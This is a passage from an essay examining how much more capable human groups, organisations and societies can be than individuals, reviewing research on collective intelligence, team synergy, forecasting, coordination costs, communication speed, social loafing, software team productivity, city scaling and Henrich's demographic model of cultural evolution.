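Other researchers ask whether a group that does well at one task tends to do well at others. Individuals do, and a single statistical factor, usually called general intelligence, typically accounts for 30–50% of the variation in their scores across different mental tests. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups.

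In one study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations, and then played draughts against a computer. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and it predicted their success at draughts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52. Success at draughts correlated only weakly with the intelligence of the average member (0.18) and of the cleverest member (0.13), and both correlations could be due to chance. A second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, found a similar factor.

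Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and if the conversation was not dominated by a few people. This would be encouraging for efforts to raise collective capability without changing brains, since it is much easier to get people to take turns than to make them smarter.

Later evidence is mixed. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Crede and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed six samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. It suggested that participants who made little effort might have inflated even that, since a group that isn't trying will do badly at everything. *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018) replied in defence of the original finding. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which Woolley and Malone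 also co-wrote, combined 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and reported strong support for a general factor.

Independent researchers have found weaker support for the collective intelligence factor. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, put its average correlation with performance on separate test tasks at 0.26, which means it accounts for about 7% of the variation. Only five of their eight samples, with fewer than half of the groups, had taken members' individual intelligence into account. A later study, *High-performing teams*, found no significant link with any of the original explanations, which were turn-taking, emotion-reading and the share of women in the group.

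Even the factor's supporters now describe something more complicated. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) fitted a model with three components (memory, attention and reasoning) to a dataset the same size as Riedl's. Some groups may well be good at most things, but it isn't clear how much this tells us beyond what we'd learn from knowing who is in them.

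The bigger problem with using the factor to estimate a ceiling is that it only ranks groups against each other. The top-ranked group could still do worse than its best member would have done alone. *Collective intelligence in teams*, a review of the field, treats whether groups outperform their members as a separate line of research, on what it calls synergy.

### Harder tasks favour groups

*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) tested synergy directly. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms, trying to satisfy as many preferences as possible while following rules such as who could not live next to whom. The experimenters could make the task harder by adding students, rooms or rules. *Empirica*, a paper on the software behind the experiment, explains that participants first did the task alone, so that the researchers could measure their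 individual skill, and later worked in teams.

Groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual on complex versions of the task, but not on simple ones. This makes sense, because an easy problem has little to divide and talking about it takes time.

Efficiency here combines the quality of a solution with the time it took, so a group could be more efficient than the best individual without finding a better solution. Almaatouq's advice to managers, as presented by MIT Sloan, the business school where he works, also emphasizes speed. Managers who want a workable solution as fast as possible should give complex problems to a group and simple ones to people working independently. The experiment provides little evidence on whether a group can solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone, even with more time.

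### Forecasting in teams

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, ran for much longer than any of these experiments. It competed in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of events such as elections, wars and currency movements, and the organisers scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known.

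In the first year, the project randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to online teams. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the teams were 23% more accurate on average. The project then put the top 2% of forecasters in teams together, and their accuracy improved by about half. Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, beat ordinary teams by around 20%, but the elite teams beat the markets by 15–30%.

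The random assignment makes the 23% figure fairly convincing. The improvement among elite forecasters is harder to interpret, because the project put all of them in teams and had no similar people working alone for comparison. They also had a year's practice and a flattering new title, which may have motivated them to do better.

The project got a further gain from how it combined forecasts. If several people each have a different piece of evidence that an event will happen, all of them will be too cautious, and so will their average. The project therefore pushed the average away from 50%. To illustrate, squaring the odds would turn a 70% forecast into about 84%. The adjustment helped less with the elite teams, whose members had already shared what they knew.

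Averaging alone could not have produced this. The formula for averages treats people's estimates as the truth plus noise, but people also know different things, so a group that pools its knowledge can justifiably be more confident than any of its members. Pooling still has a limit, because some events depend on chance or on decisions nobody has made yet.

### Does diversity beat ability?

If shared mistakes hold groups back, choosing members who think differently from one another might work better than choosing the best ones. The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made a strong version of this claim in 2004, based on a computer simulation and a theorem.

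In the simulation, simple agents look for high values on a circle of 2,000 positions, each with a random value. Each agent has three numbers, such as 2, 7 and 11, and checks the positions that many steps ahead. If it finds a higher value, it moves there. In a group, each agent starts from where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when no agent can improve on the current position. A group of ten randomly chosen agents did slightly better, on average, than a group of the ten agents that were best on their own. The best agents tended to have similar numbers, so they got stuck in the same places.

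The theorem generalises this. It assumes that whenever the group hasn't found the best solution, some agent in the population can improve on the group's current one. A large enough random group will then almost certainly contain every agent needed to reach the best solution. The best individuals, drawn from an even larger population, will be nearly identical, so they will get stuck at the same solution.

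The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argued that this theorem has almost no content because its conclusion follows immediately from its assumptions. They guarantee that the random group always succeeds and that the group of top performers amounts to a single agent who sometimes fails. She also found a repairable error in the original statement and objected to using the theorem as mathematical proof that diverse groups of people do better.

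Thompson's criticism seems right about the theorem. The simulation is more informative, but its result depends heavily on its random landscape. When neighbouring positions have unrelated values, doing well in one place gives an agent no particular insight into another, so the top performers have hardly any expertise. Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) found that groups of top performers did better on smoother landscapes, where skill carries over. Most real fields have a lot of structure. Ten randomly chosen adults would not design a better bridge than ten engineers, though ten engineers with different specialities might well do better than ten with the same one.

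### Kasparov versus the World

The chess game that Yudkowsky cites as evidence against large groups is a good test of whether a crowd can form one coherent plan. On 21 June 1999, Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated player, began a game on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to join. Each side had a day per move. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined the World team, which chose its moves by vote.

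A plain vote could easily have produced incoherent play. If 40% of voters want to attack and 60% want to defend, and different people vote each day, the team may switch back and forth between attacking and defending. Microsoft tried to prevent this by appointing four strong young players as advisers, who published recommendations before each vote. Anyone could also discuss the position on a public forum.

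One of the advisers, Irina Krush, became the team's coordinator in practice. She was fifteen and had won the American women's championship the year before. She found an unusual tenth move, which the World played, and it led to an unfamiliar position. She and her colleagues then collected the best suggestions from the forum and from professional players, including a group of Russian grandmasters, and organised them into a shared analysis of possible continuations. For roughly the next forty moves, voters followed nearly all of her recommendations.

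The arrangement broke down near the end. At move 51 the World voted against Krush's recommendation, and one participant claimed to have stuffed the ballot. At move 58 her recommendation appeared too late for many voters, and the World chose a weaker move. Kasparov won on 22 October, after 62 moves. He said that he had never put so much effort into a game, and he admitted to reading the World's forum during play.

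Yudkowsky is right that 50,000 people failed to outplay Kasparov, but Kasparov was not on their team, so the result doesn't show whether a group can outperform its own best member. Krush would almost certainly have lost much sooner if she had played him alone. The World probably played well above the level of any of its regular contributors, and it might have done even better if Kasparov hadn't been able to read its plans.

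The game is also weak evidence that adding people is enough to improve a group's play. Most of the 50,000 did little more than vote, and the good moves came from a much smaller group whose ideas one person organised. When that person's advice arrived late, the tens of thousands of other players could not make up for it.

### Proving a theorem in public

The Polymath Project tried open collaboration on mathematics. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether "massively collaborative mathematics" was possible. As a test, he proposed looking for a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which mathematicians had proved only with advanced machinery from a different field. Roughly, the theorem is that if you fill any fixed fraction of the squares in a game of noughts and crosses, you can't avoid completing a line once the board has enough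 dimensions.

Gowers asked people to post short comments with unfinished ideas, and not to do long calculations in private. After 37 days he announced that they had probably succeeded. By then 27 people had written about 800 comments, totaling around 170,000 words. The group had also found a way to prove a more general result than he had originally aimed for.

Mathematics suits this approach better than chess does. Anyone with the right training can check a step, so a good idea has a fair chance of being accepted even if a beginner suggests it. Mistakes also do very little harm, because the group can go back and try something else, whereas a chess team can't take back a bad move.

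However, Polymath's contributors included two Fields Medal winners, Gowers himself and Terence Tao, so ordinary people were not solely responsible for its success, and several later projects stalled. In another project, progress alternated between individuals and the group. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. A Polymath group improved his method step by step and lowered the number to 4,680. Then James Maynard, also working alone, found a different method that gave 600. The group combined the two approaches and reached 246.

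The group was excellent at developing an idea fully, but individuals made the two biggest advances. This is only one case, and Maynard's breakthrough was hardly independent of other people, since he knew of Zhang's result and could build on decades of earlier work.

### Are corporations already superintelligent?

Some people argue that superintelligence is already here, because corporations pursue goals and do things that no single person could. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers cites Apple as a company distinct from the people in it, since it replaced its founder Steve Jobs in 1985 and carried on. But he considers a company's intelligence only partly distinct from that of its people.

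AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* argues that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense. They come closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, because they can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. They lack superhuman speed, since no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. They also lack superhuman quality of thought. For example, ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity.

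A reader who commented on AI Impacts' survey proposed a stricter test, that a superintelligence should not make mistakes that people can recognise as mistakes. Modern chess programs pass this test against ordinary players. If one makes a strange move, an amateur should assume the move is good. Companies regularly fail the test. A firm's share price often jumps when it sacks its chief executive, because investors had seen the problem for years.

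The reply on the same page was that efficiency is relative. A company may look foolish next to a whole market, which draws on many more people, and still be a powerful agent. This view has some merit, because a large company has thousands of critics and some will be right on any given occasion, just as the best of a thousand guesses will usually be good. It is much harder to find one critic who would reliably run the company better.

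The experiments mostly support AISafety.info's mixed verdict. Groups far outperform individuals when members' contributions can be added together or the work can be divided among specialists, and both are true of designing a smartphone. Their advantage is smaller when someone has to choose a single strategy. To win a chess match, a company would do best to hire a great player and let them choose the moves, perhaps with help from a few good analysts.

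However, most laboratory groups consist of three to five strangers who work together for a few hours, while companies select and train people and refine their procedures over decades. Three people may be enough for a letter puzzle, but we can infer little from that about how many an aircraft manufacturer needs. Familiarity alone seems to matter. In a 2015 study that AI Impacts describes, groups with a history of working together detected lies better than newly formed ones. Earlier research had found newly formed groups no better at this than individuals.

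One reader of the AISafety.info article went further and saw no reason why a sufficiently clever organisation of ordinary minds couldn't achieve superhuman depth or speed. The claim about depth is close to the argument that a crowd could simulate a greater mind, and it has the same problem with time. The claim about speed seems wrong, because a group can't react faster than the people in it.

The physicists in AISafety.info's example are average by assumption, so the example excludes the people who matter most when a group picks the best answer. Humanity as a whole includes them. By the bell-curve calculation, the best of 100,000 randomly chosen people would be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. If Einstein had been one of the ten thousand physicists, the others would have had the easier job of checking his theory, as astronomers did during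 the solar eclipse of 1919.

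## What stops a larger group from being proportionally more capable?

Ten thousand physicists could have checked Einstein's theory and worked out its consequences faster than he could alone, but nowhere near ten thousand times faster. Some steps have to wait for others, people spend time explaining things to each other, newcomers need training, and a few of the physicists would probably have left the work to everyone else. The upper limit on what a group can do depends on where these losses come from, because better organisation can reduce those that come from how the group works together but not those that come from the brain, which will remain as long as people are unenhanced.

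### Work that has to wait

Suppose a job takes one person 100 days, and 95 of those days are work that people can divide among themselves. The other five days consist of steps that have to happen one after another. Nineteen people can finish the divisible part in five days, so the whole job takes ten. With a million people, the divisible part takes almost no time, but the job still takes five days.

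Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, generalises this. If a fraction *p* of the work is divisible and *n* people share it equally, the job goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

As *n* grows, *p*/*n* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*). For work that is 95% divisible, the limit is 20.

| People | Speed-up if 50% is divisible | If 95% is divisible | If 99% is divisible |
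|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 20 | 100 |

These are best cases, because the formula assumes that dividing the work costs nothing.

Amdahl's law limits how fast a group can do a fixed job, but it is much less of a limit on how much work the group can do. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people who get more processors usually take on bigger problems. Suppose a thousand people take on a bigger project that lasts 100 days, and the sequential part still takes five. They could do 95,000 person-days of divisible work in the other 95 days. One person would need about 950 times as long to do the whole project.

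Organisation can also change *p*. Engineers can design an aircraft's wings and cabin at the same time if they first agree on how the two will fit together. In 2020 vaccine makers began large-scale production before their trials had finished, which saved months at the risk of having to throw the doses away. But the trials still had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. And a proof in which every step depends on the last can go no faster than a person can think. Reorganising can shorten the sequential part of most projects, but the remaining steps still limit the project's speed, whether they depend on human thought or on events outside anyone's control.

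Adding people can even slow a project down. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, summed up his experience as "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". New programmers have to learn how the system works, and the people best placed to teach them have to take time away from finishing it.

Suppose four programmers have four weeks of work left, or 16 person-weeks, when four newcomers join. For four weeks the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of the original team's time, so the team completes only 8 of the 16 person-weeks. All eight people then finish the rest in one week, and the project takes five weeks instead of four. Under these assumptions, the newcomers save time only if more than six weeks of work remained when they joined. With twelve weeks left, the enlarged team would finish in nine.

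Brooks's law is therefore mainly about timing. A manager can avoid the problem by hiring early, or by giving newcomers parts of the job that need little explanation. The delay itself is harder to remove, because people need time to understand something complicated.

### The cost of keeping everyone informed

A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five people make 10 pairs, 50 make 1,225 and 500 make 124,750. If everyone in the group of 500 spent five minutes a week talking one-on-one with each colleague, each person would spend about 42 hours a week in these conversations.

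Organisations avoid this by cutting most of the links. A company with one director, ten senior managers, 100 junior managers and 1,000 workers needs only 1,110 reporting links, although its staff form 616,605 pairs. Hierarchies also deepen slowly as they grow. With ten people under each manager, ten levels below the top would be enough to include all of humanity.

However, hierarchies lose information. Suppose each worker writes ten pages a month, and each manager condenses the pages they receive into ten for their own boss. A thousand workers would write 10,000 pages, and the director would read 100. Most of what gets cut probably doesn't matter, but a junior manager can't always tell what does. A slightly odd test result may look trivial to someone who doesn't know that three other departments have had one too. Ought's judges missed the scattered hints in film reviews for much the same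 reason.

Groups can also divide the work so that people need to communicate less. Brains seem to do this too. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a larger brain can't keep its neurons as well connected as a smaller one can, so large mammals group their neurons into tightly connected modules with few long-distance links, rather like departments in a company. The remaining long links are valuable. In one study of 29 people, those whose brain areas communicated most directly had the best working memory. Similarly, a company whose departments stopped talking to each other would spend less time in meetings but would probably work less well.

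### How fast can people exchange information?

Better organisation can change who talks to whom, but it can't make people talk much faster. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) compared 17 languages in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* and found that speech carries about 39 bits of information a second on average. One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A syllable conveys from 5 to 8 bits depending on the language, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary by the French research organisation CNRS. Speakers compensate by talking faster when each syllable conveys less. To reach 39 bits a second, they need nearly eight syllables a second at 5 bits each, but only about five at 8 bits each.

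At 39 bits a second, someone who listened to colleagues for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would take in only about 35 megabytes a year. A home internet connection of 100 megabits a second could deliver that in three seconds.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the rate for human behaviour in general even lower, at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The figure is similar for blindfolded speedcubing, in which players study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record holder memorised one in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second.

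The results vary more than the headline figure suggests. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It gives 28 to 45 for reading, 39 for speech (Coupé's figure) and 13 for listening to English. Some of the gap between 13 and 39 is probably due to differences in method. Coupé's team accounted for how well one syllable predicts the next, while the estimate of one bit per character behind the figure of 13 also accounts for longer patterns in English.

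The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the figure omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that counting them would make the rate vastly higher. He accepted the figure for conscious tasks, which matter more for cognitive work. Zheng and Meister also doubt that the brain absorbs much information unconsciously. Kittens raised among vertical stripes develop differently wired visual systems, but Zheng and Meister calculate that learning which angles are common in such a room takes only about two bits.

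More importantly, the rate measures only choices between outcomes, not the thought behind them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder does not. A grandmaster who chooses one of 30 legal moves produces about five bits, whether the decision took a second or half an hour. So 10 bits a second is a poor measure of how well someone thinks, but a better guide to how quickly people can pass on their thoughts, which is what matters for a group.

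Thinking about several things at once would help, but people seem unable to do it. Meister told Scientific American that the reason is "a deep mystery", and another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, suspected that even neural engineering might not get around the speed limit. Reorganisation certainly can't get around it, but it can make better use of the few bits available. Writing lets one person reach millions of readers, though each still has to read at human speed. People who share a lot of background also need fewer words, so a surgical team that has worked together for years can get by with a few words that nobody else would understand.

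### Every expert starts as a baby

People also take in knowledge slowly, and they can't pass it on directly. A 30-year-old researcher has usually spent about 25 years in education, and everything she hasn't written down or taught to someone is lost when she dies. In the 2000s the United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a classified material in some of its nuclear warheads. The government had kept few records of the process, and nearly everyone who knew it had retired or left.

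In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that this gets worse as knowledge accumulates, because innovators have more to learn before they can add anything new. They can respond by studying for longer, which leaves less of their lives for innovation, or by specialising more narrowly, which makes them depend on others. For instance, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither of them really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, who did.

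Jones tested the idea on 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technological categories he examined. People who invented alone also became less likely to switch fields between patents. Jones then used a public records website to find the birth dates of about 55,000 inventors. Their average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade.

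If training grew by 0.66 years every decade for a century, a career that now lasts from age 30 to 65 would lose 6.6 of its 35 years, or about 19%. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Jones (2010) found a similar trend among the most distinguished innovators in *Age and Great Invention*: they were productive over a shrinking part of their lives. He noted that the loss would be especially severe if people are naturally most able when young.

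Jones found that fields that build on more prior knowledge have larger teams and narrower specialists, but their inventors are no older when they start. Jones attributes this to career choice. If one of these fields required much more study without paying better, fewer people would enter it. Those who enter therefore study for about as long as people in other fields and learn a narrower part of their own.

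Jones's data could have other explanations. Companies may have become more generous about whom they name on patents, and cheaper communication would have made teams more attractive even if knowledge had not grown. The inventors whose ages Jones could find were also not a random sample, and he counted only those who first appeared in the data after 1985 and were then between 25 and 35. Still, the trends fit together well, and it would be odd if a growing body of knowledge put no extra burden on newcomers.

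Organisation can reduce the time people spend learning what is already known. Good textbooks condense old discoveries, and nobody has to master every obsolete technique to work at the frontier. Schools could probably teach most people faster than they do. But no school can copy a surgeon's skill into a student's brain, so each generation has to spend a large part of its life learning what earlier generations knew. Specialisation reduces how much each person needs to learn, but increases the number of people who have to talk to each other.

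### Do people try less hard in groups?

In 1913, the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann published measurements of how much physical work people did alone and in groups. In groups of two, each person worked at 93% of the rate of someone alone. This fell to 77% in groups of four and 49% in groups of eight. Eight people together therefore did slightly less than four times the work of one person, and no more than a group of seven did.

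The Ringelmann effect, the fall in individual output as a group grows, has two causes. People may try less hard, or their efforts may fail to add up because, for example, they pull on a rope at different moments. In 1979 the psychologist Bibb Latané and his colleagues separated the two by asking blindfolded students with headphones to shout as loudly as they could. Students who thought they were shouting with five others, but were really alone, made 74% as much noise as when they knew they were alone. Real groups of six made only 36% of the noise their members could make separately, with poor coordination accounting for the additional loss.

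In a later experiment, the reduction in effort largely disappeared when students believed the experimenters could tell how loudly each of them was shouting. This suggests that organisers can limit the loss by making individual contributions visible, although contributions to a research project are harder to measure than shouting.

People working in a group have an economic reason to slack. If 100 people share their earnings equally, someone who works harder and earns the group an extra £1,000 receives only £10 of it. Bonuses can strengthen the incentive to work, but they may also encourage people to pursue whatever the employer measures, even when it isn't useful. Between 2002 and 2016, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without their customers' permission because their managers set aggressive sales targets.

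Sometimes everyone would prefer a different arrangement but nobody can move to it alone. In the 1960s Swedes drove on the left, although their neighbours drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. A driver who changed sides alone would have risked a head-on collision, so the government moved the whole country to the right on one morning in September 1967. Academic publishing is harder to fix. Many researchers dislike the most prestigious journals, but one who avoids them may not get a job, and no government can order every university in the world to change at the same time.

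These losses come from people's interests and from what they can observe about each other, rather than from limits on how well they can think. Better rules could in principle remove most of the losses, but writing those rules is a group task with the same problems, since people who benefit from the current arrangement often help decide whether it changes.

### Two studies of software teams that disagree

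Open-source software is a good place to measure how all these losses combine, because projects keep a public record of every commit (a set of changes that a developer submits). Even so, two research groups connected with ETH Zurich reached opposite conclusions.

*How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) studied 164 software projects. It divided each project's history into five-day periods and compared the number of active developers, *c*, with the number of commits. On average, commits grew in proportion to *c*^(4/3), so twice as many developers produced about 2.5 times as many commits.

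One suggested explanation for output growing faster than group size is that one person's contribution might prompt others, for example by introducing a feature that others then fix or extend. Another is that a few developers contribute vastly more than the rest, and larger groups are more likely to include one. If contributions are unequal enough, the group's total will grow faster than its size even if nobody becomes more productive by working with others. For the Apache web server, this second mechanism alone predicts an exponent of only about 1.1, well below the measured 1.5, so it can't fully explain the growth.

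Timing may also explain part of it. Before a release, more developers are likely to be active, and each may work harder. The weeks with the most developers would then also have the most output per person, even though the extra developers didn't cause the increase.

Ingo Scholtes and colleagues (2016) found the reverse in 58 large projects with more than 30,000 developers. They counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a member of the team. The number of commits per member then fell in proportion to the team's size to the power −0.75. On that estimate, doubling a team raises its total output by only 19%. (Economists use a similar exponent, λ, to describe how the pace of research depends on the number of researchers.)

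Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, replied that averages are misleading when a few people do most of the work. They also pointed out that Scholtes had chosen only projects with more than 50 developers, while most of theirs were smaller. In their data, the advantage of size faded above 30 to 50 active developers.

Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, applied each group's method to the other's projects and found that the choice of method mattered more than the choice of projects. This weakens the case for a compromise in which small teams gain from size and large ones lose. The table shows the share of projects in which output grew faster than the team.

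| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's original | 99% | 95% |
| Sornette's, keeping all periods | 91% | 72% |
| Scholtes's original | 18% | 0% |
| Scholtes's, without the first 330 days | 43% | 19% |

Sornette's method discarded periods in which the relationship between team size and output was not statistically significant, which tended to remove the weakest relationships. Scholtes's method included the first days of each project, when a few founders often upload a large amount of code they wrote earlier, so small teams looked more productive than they were. Correcting both problems narrows the gap between the methods, but about 49 percentage points remain.

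In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) studied 201 software projects chosen to cover the full range of team sizes. Individual productivity fell as teams grew, and the structure of collaboration could explain the decline. According to Gut and Goldman's account of the study, teams of fewer than 20 gained slightly from size and larger ones lost. Productivity was also lower where developers more often edited code that someone else had written. An earlier paper, *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019), treats such editing as a sign of how much coordination a team needs.

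If coordination is the cause, large teams could recover some of the loss by dividing the code so that people rarely have to change each other's work. Concentrating the work may help too. Gut and Goldman describe a study of small projects, which found that teams were more productive when a few developers did most of the work and the others contributed occasionally. Brooks had recommended something similar, a "surgical team" in which a few specialists write most of the code and everyone else supports them.

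We can learn little about quality from these studies because they count commits or edits, and many small corrections may be worth less than one good idea.

### Why do cities and companies scale differently?

The physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West and their colleagues have looked for similar patterns in cities. In 2007 they reported that many of a city's outputs grow faster than its population. In American cities, new patents scaled with population to the power 1.27, and total wages to the power 1.12. On those figures, a city twice as large has about 21% more new patents and 9% more wages per person.

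Bettencourt and West examined more than 23,000 publicly traded firms and found that profit per employee shrank as the number of employees grew. West blamed bureaucracy, and he may be right, but profit is not the same as output. A large company may expand into less profitable markets because they still add to its total profit, and its profit per employee would then fall even if its staff worked together perfectly.

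A plausible reason for the difference is that a company has to coordinate its employees, while a city mostly leaves its residents to find the few people they want to work with and ignore everyone else. A bigger city therefore gives residents more people to choose from without requiring more meetings.

The evidence for the city exponents is weaker than it looks. In 2011 the statistician Cosma Shalizi reanalysed data on American cities' economic output and personal income. He found that the data could not distinguish a power law from other relationships, including logarithmic growth, and that population explained relatively little of the variation between cities. A plot of city totals looks neat partly because large cities have more of almost everything. Highly productive specialist industries, which tend to cluster in large cities, could account for those cities' remaining advantage.

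Elsa Arcaute and colleagues (2015) tried many ways of drawing city boundaries in England and Wales. Most of the outputs they examined grew roughly in proportion to population wherever they drew the boundaries. For the others, the scaling exponent depended heavily on the boundary.

Even a reliable exponent would be hard to apply to humanity as a whole. Ambitious and inventive people move to big cities, which makes those cities more productive partly at the expense of the places they left, but humanity as a whole has nowhere else to draw people from.

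## How has the capability of whole societies grown, and is it slowing?

Humanity has become vastly more capable. Twelve thousand years ago nearly everyone lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. People can now edit genes and land vehicles on Mars, although their brains are about the same size as before. Much of the change happened in the last 300 years, or about twelve generations, which is far too little time for evolution to have made people much cleverer. The growth must have come almost entirely from more knowledge, better tools, larger populations and better connections between people.

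In *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?*, the economist Brad DeLong calls humanity an "anthology intelligence" and thinks it already amounts to a superintelligence. He draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who thinks people are not especially impressive next to other apes in problem-solving tests, and that their advantage comes from learning from each other. But individual intelligence still matters, because copying a difficult skill accurately takes a good deal of it.

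### How copies can improve on the original

Suppose everyone in a community tries to copy its best net-maker. Most end up with worse nets than hers, because the work is difficult and she can't explain everything she does. But they make different mistakes, and now and then someone gets lucky or tries something that works better. If there are enough learners, the best of the new nets will be better than hers, and the next generation will copy that one instead.

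Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned this idea into a model, which describes each skill with two numbers. Let *a* be how far the most common copy falls short of the original, and *b* how much the copies vary. If the copies follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the upper side, the best of *N* copies beats the most common one by *b*(ln *N* + 0.577) on average. Skill therefore changes each generation by

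change in skill = −*a* + *b*(ln *N* + 0.577)

Skill improves only if the number of learners is greater than e^(*a*/*b* − 0.577). To keep the skill from declining, a community needs about 230 learners when *a* is six times *b*, about 1,700 when it is eight times *b*, and about 12,400 when it is ten times *b*. So a small community can keep simple skills but gradually loses complicated ones, even if its members are as clever as anyone else.

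In the model, a large enough population can sustain a skill of any difficulty. But even a large increase in population helps only a little, for the same reason that the best of a billion people is not far ahead of the best of a million. Going from 1,700 learners to 12,400 lets people sustain a skill that is only a quarter harder, as measured by *a*/*b*. Writing and teaching may help more than a larger population does, because they reduce *a*.

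### What happened in Tasmania?

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich estimates that this gave about 800 learners for any one skill, leaving out children and the oldest adults and assuming that men and women learned different skills. Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. People on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several sorts of net.

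The Tasmanians seem to have once had some of these technologies and lost them. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, but fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period. Henrich's model can explain both trends if bone tools were harder to learn to make. A skill that needs 1,700 learners to improve would improve in a population with 4,000 learners and decline in one with 800, while a skill that needs 230 would improve in both.

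Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians chose to live differently. Grease may have protected them from the weather better than clothes did, and people with plenty of seals and seabirds to eat may not have needed fish. Henrich replies by comparing the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in a similar climate and hunted similar animals, yet used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. The Fuegian population was at least twice as large and had contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it harder to explain the difference by climate, but the two places also differed in many other ways.

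The evidence on fishing is disputed too. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, which Henrich takes as a sign that people stopped fishing. An archaeologist has suggested that the bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had killed. If so, it is odd that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop. Henrich's argument would hold even without the fish bones, because the Tasmanians would still have lacked fishing methods that their neighbours had.

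Vaesen objects more generally, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, that Henrich's model makes strong assumptions about how skill varies between learners and how carefully they choose whom to copy. Henrich assumes that everyone can identify the most skilful person and learn from them. He shows that if people sometimes copy their parents instead, skills change more slowly but the threshold stays the same. The assumed distribution of skill matters more, because additional learners would help less if exceptionally good copies were rarer than the Gumbel distribution implies.

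Studies comparing societies have found mixed evidence on whether larger populations have more complex tools. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) found that Pacific islands with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. But Mark Collard and colleagues (2013) found no effect of population size among hunter-gatherers in western North America, where groups with riskier food supplies had more varied tools.

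### Can a laboratory reproduce the effect?

In a controlled experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Everyone first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and could then copy other members of their group. Larger groups were less likely to lose the ability to make the net, and they improved on the original designs more often.

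Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) ran chains of ten generations of participants who had to learn an image-editing task. Skill rose along the chain when newcomers could learn from five people in the previous generation, but not when they could learn from only one. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen (2010), however, had people build paper aeroplanes and found no benefit from having more people to copy. Both results could hold if paper aeroplanes are simple enough to learn from one example.

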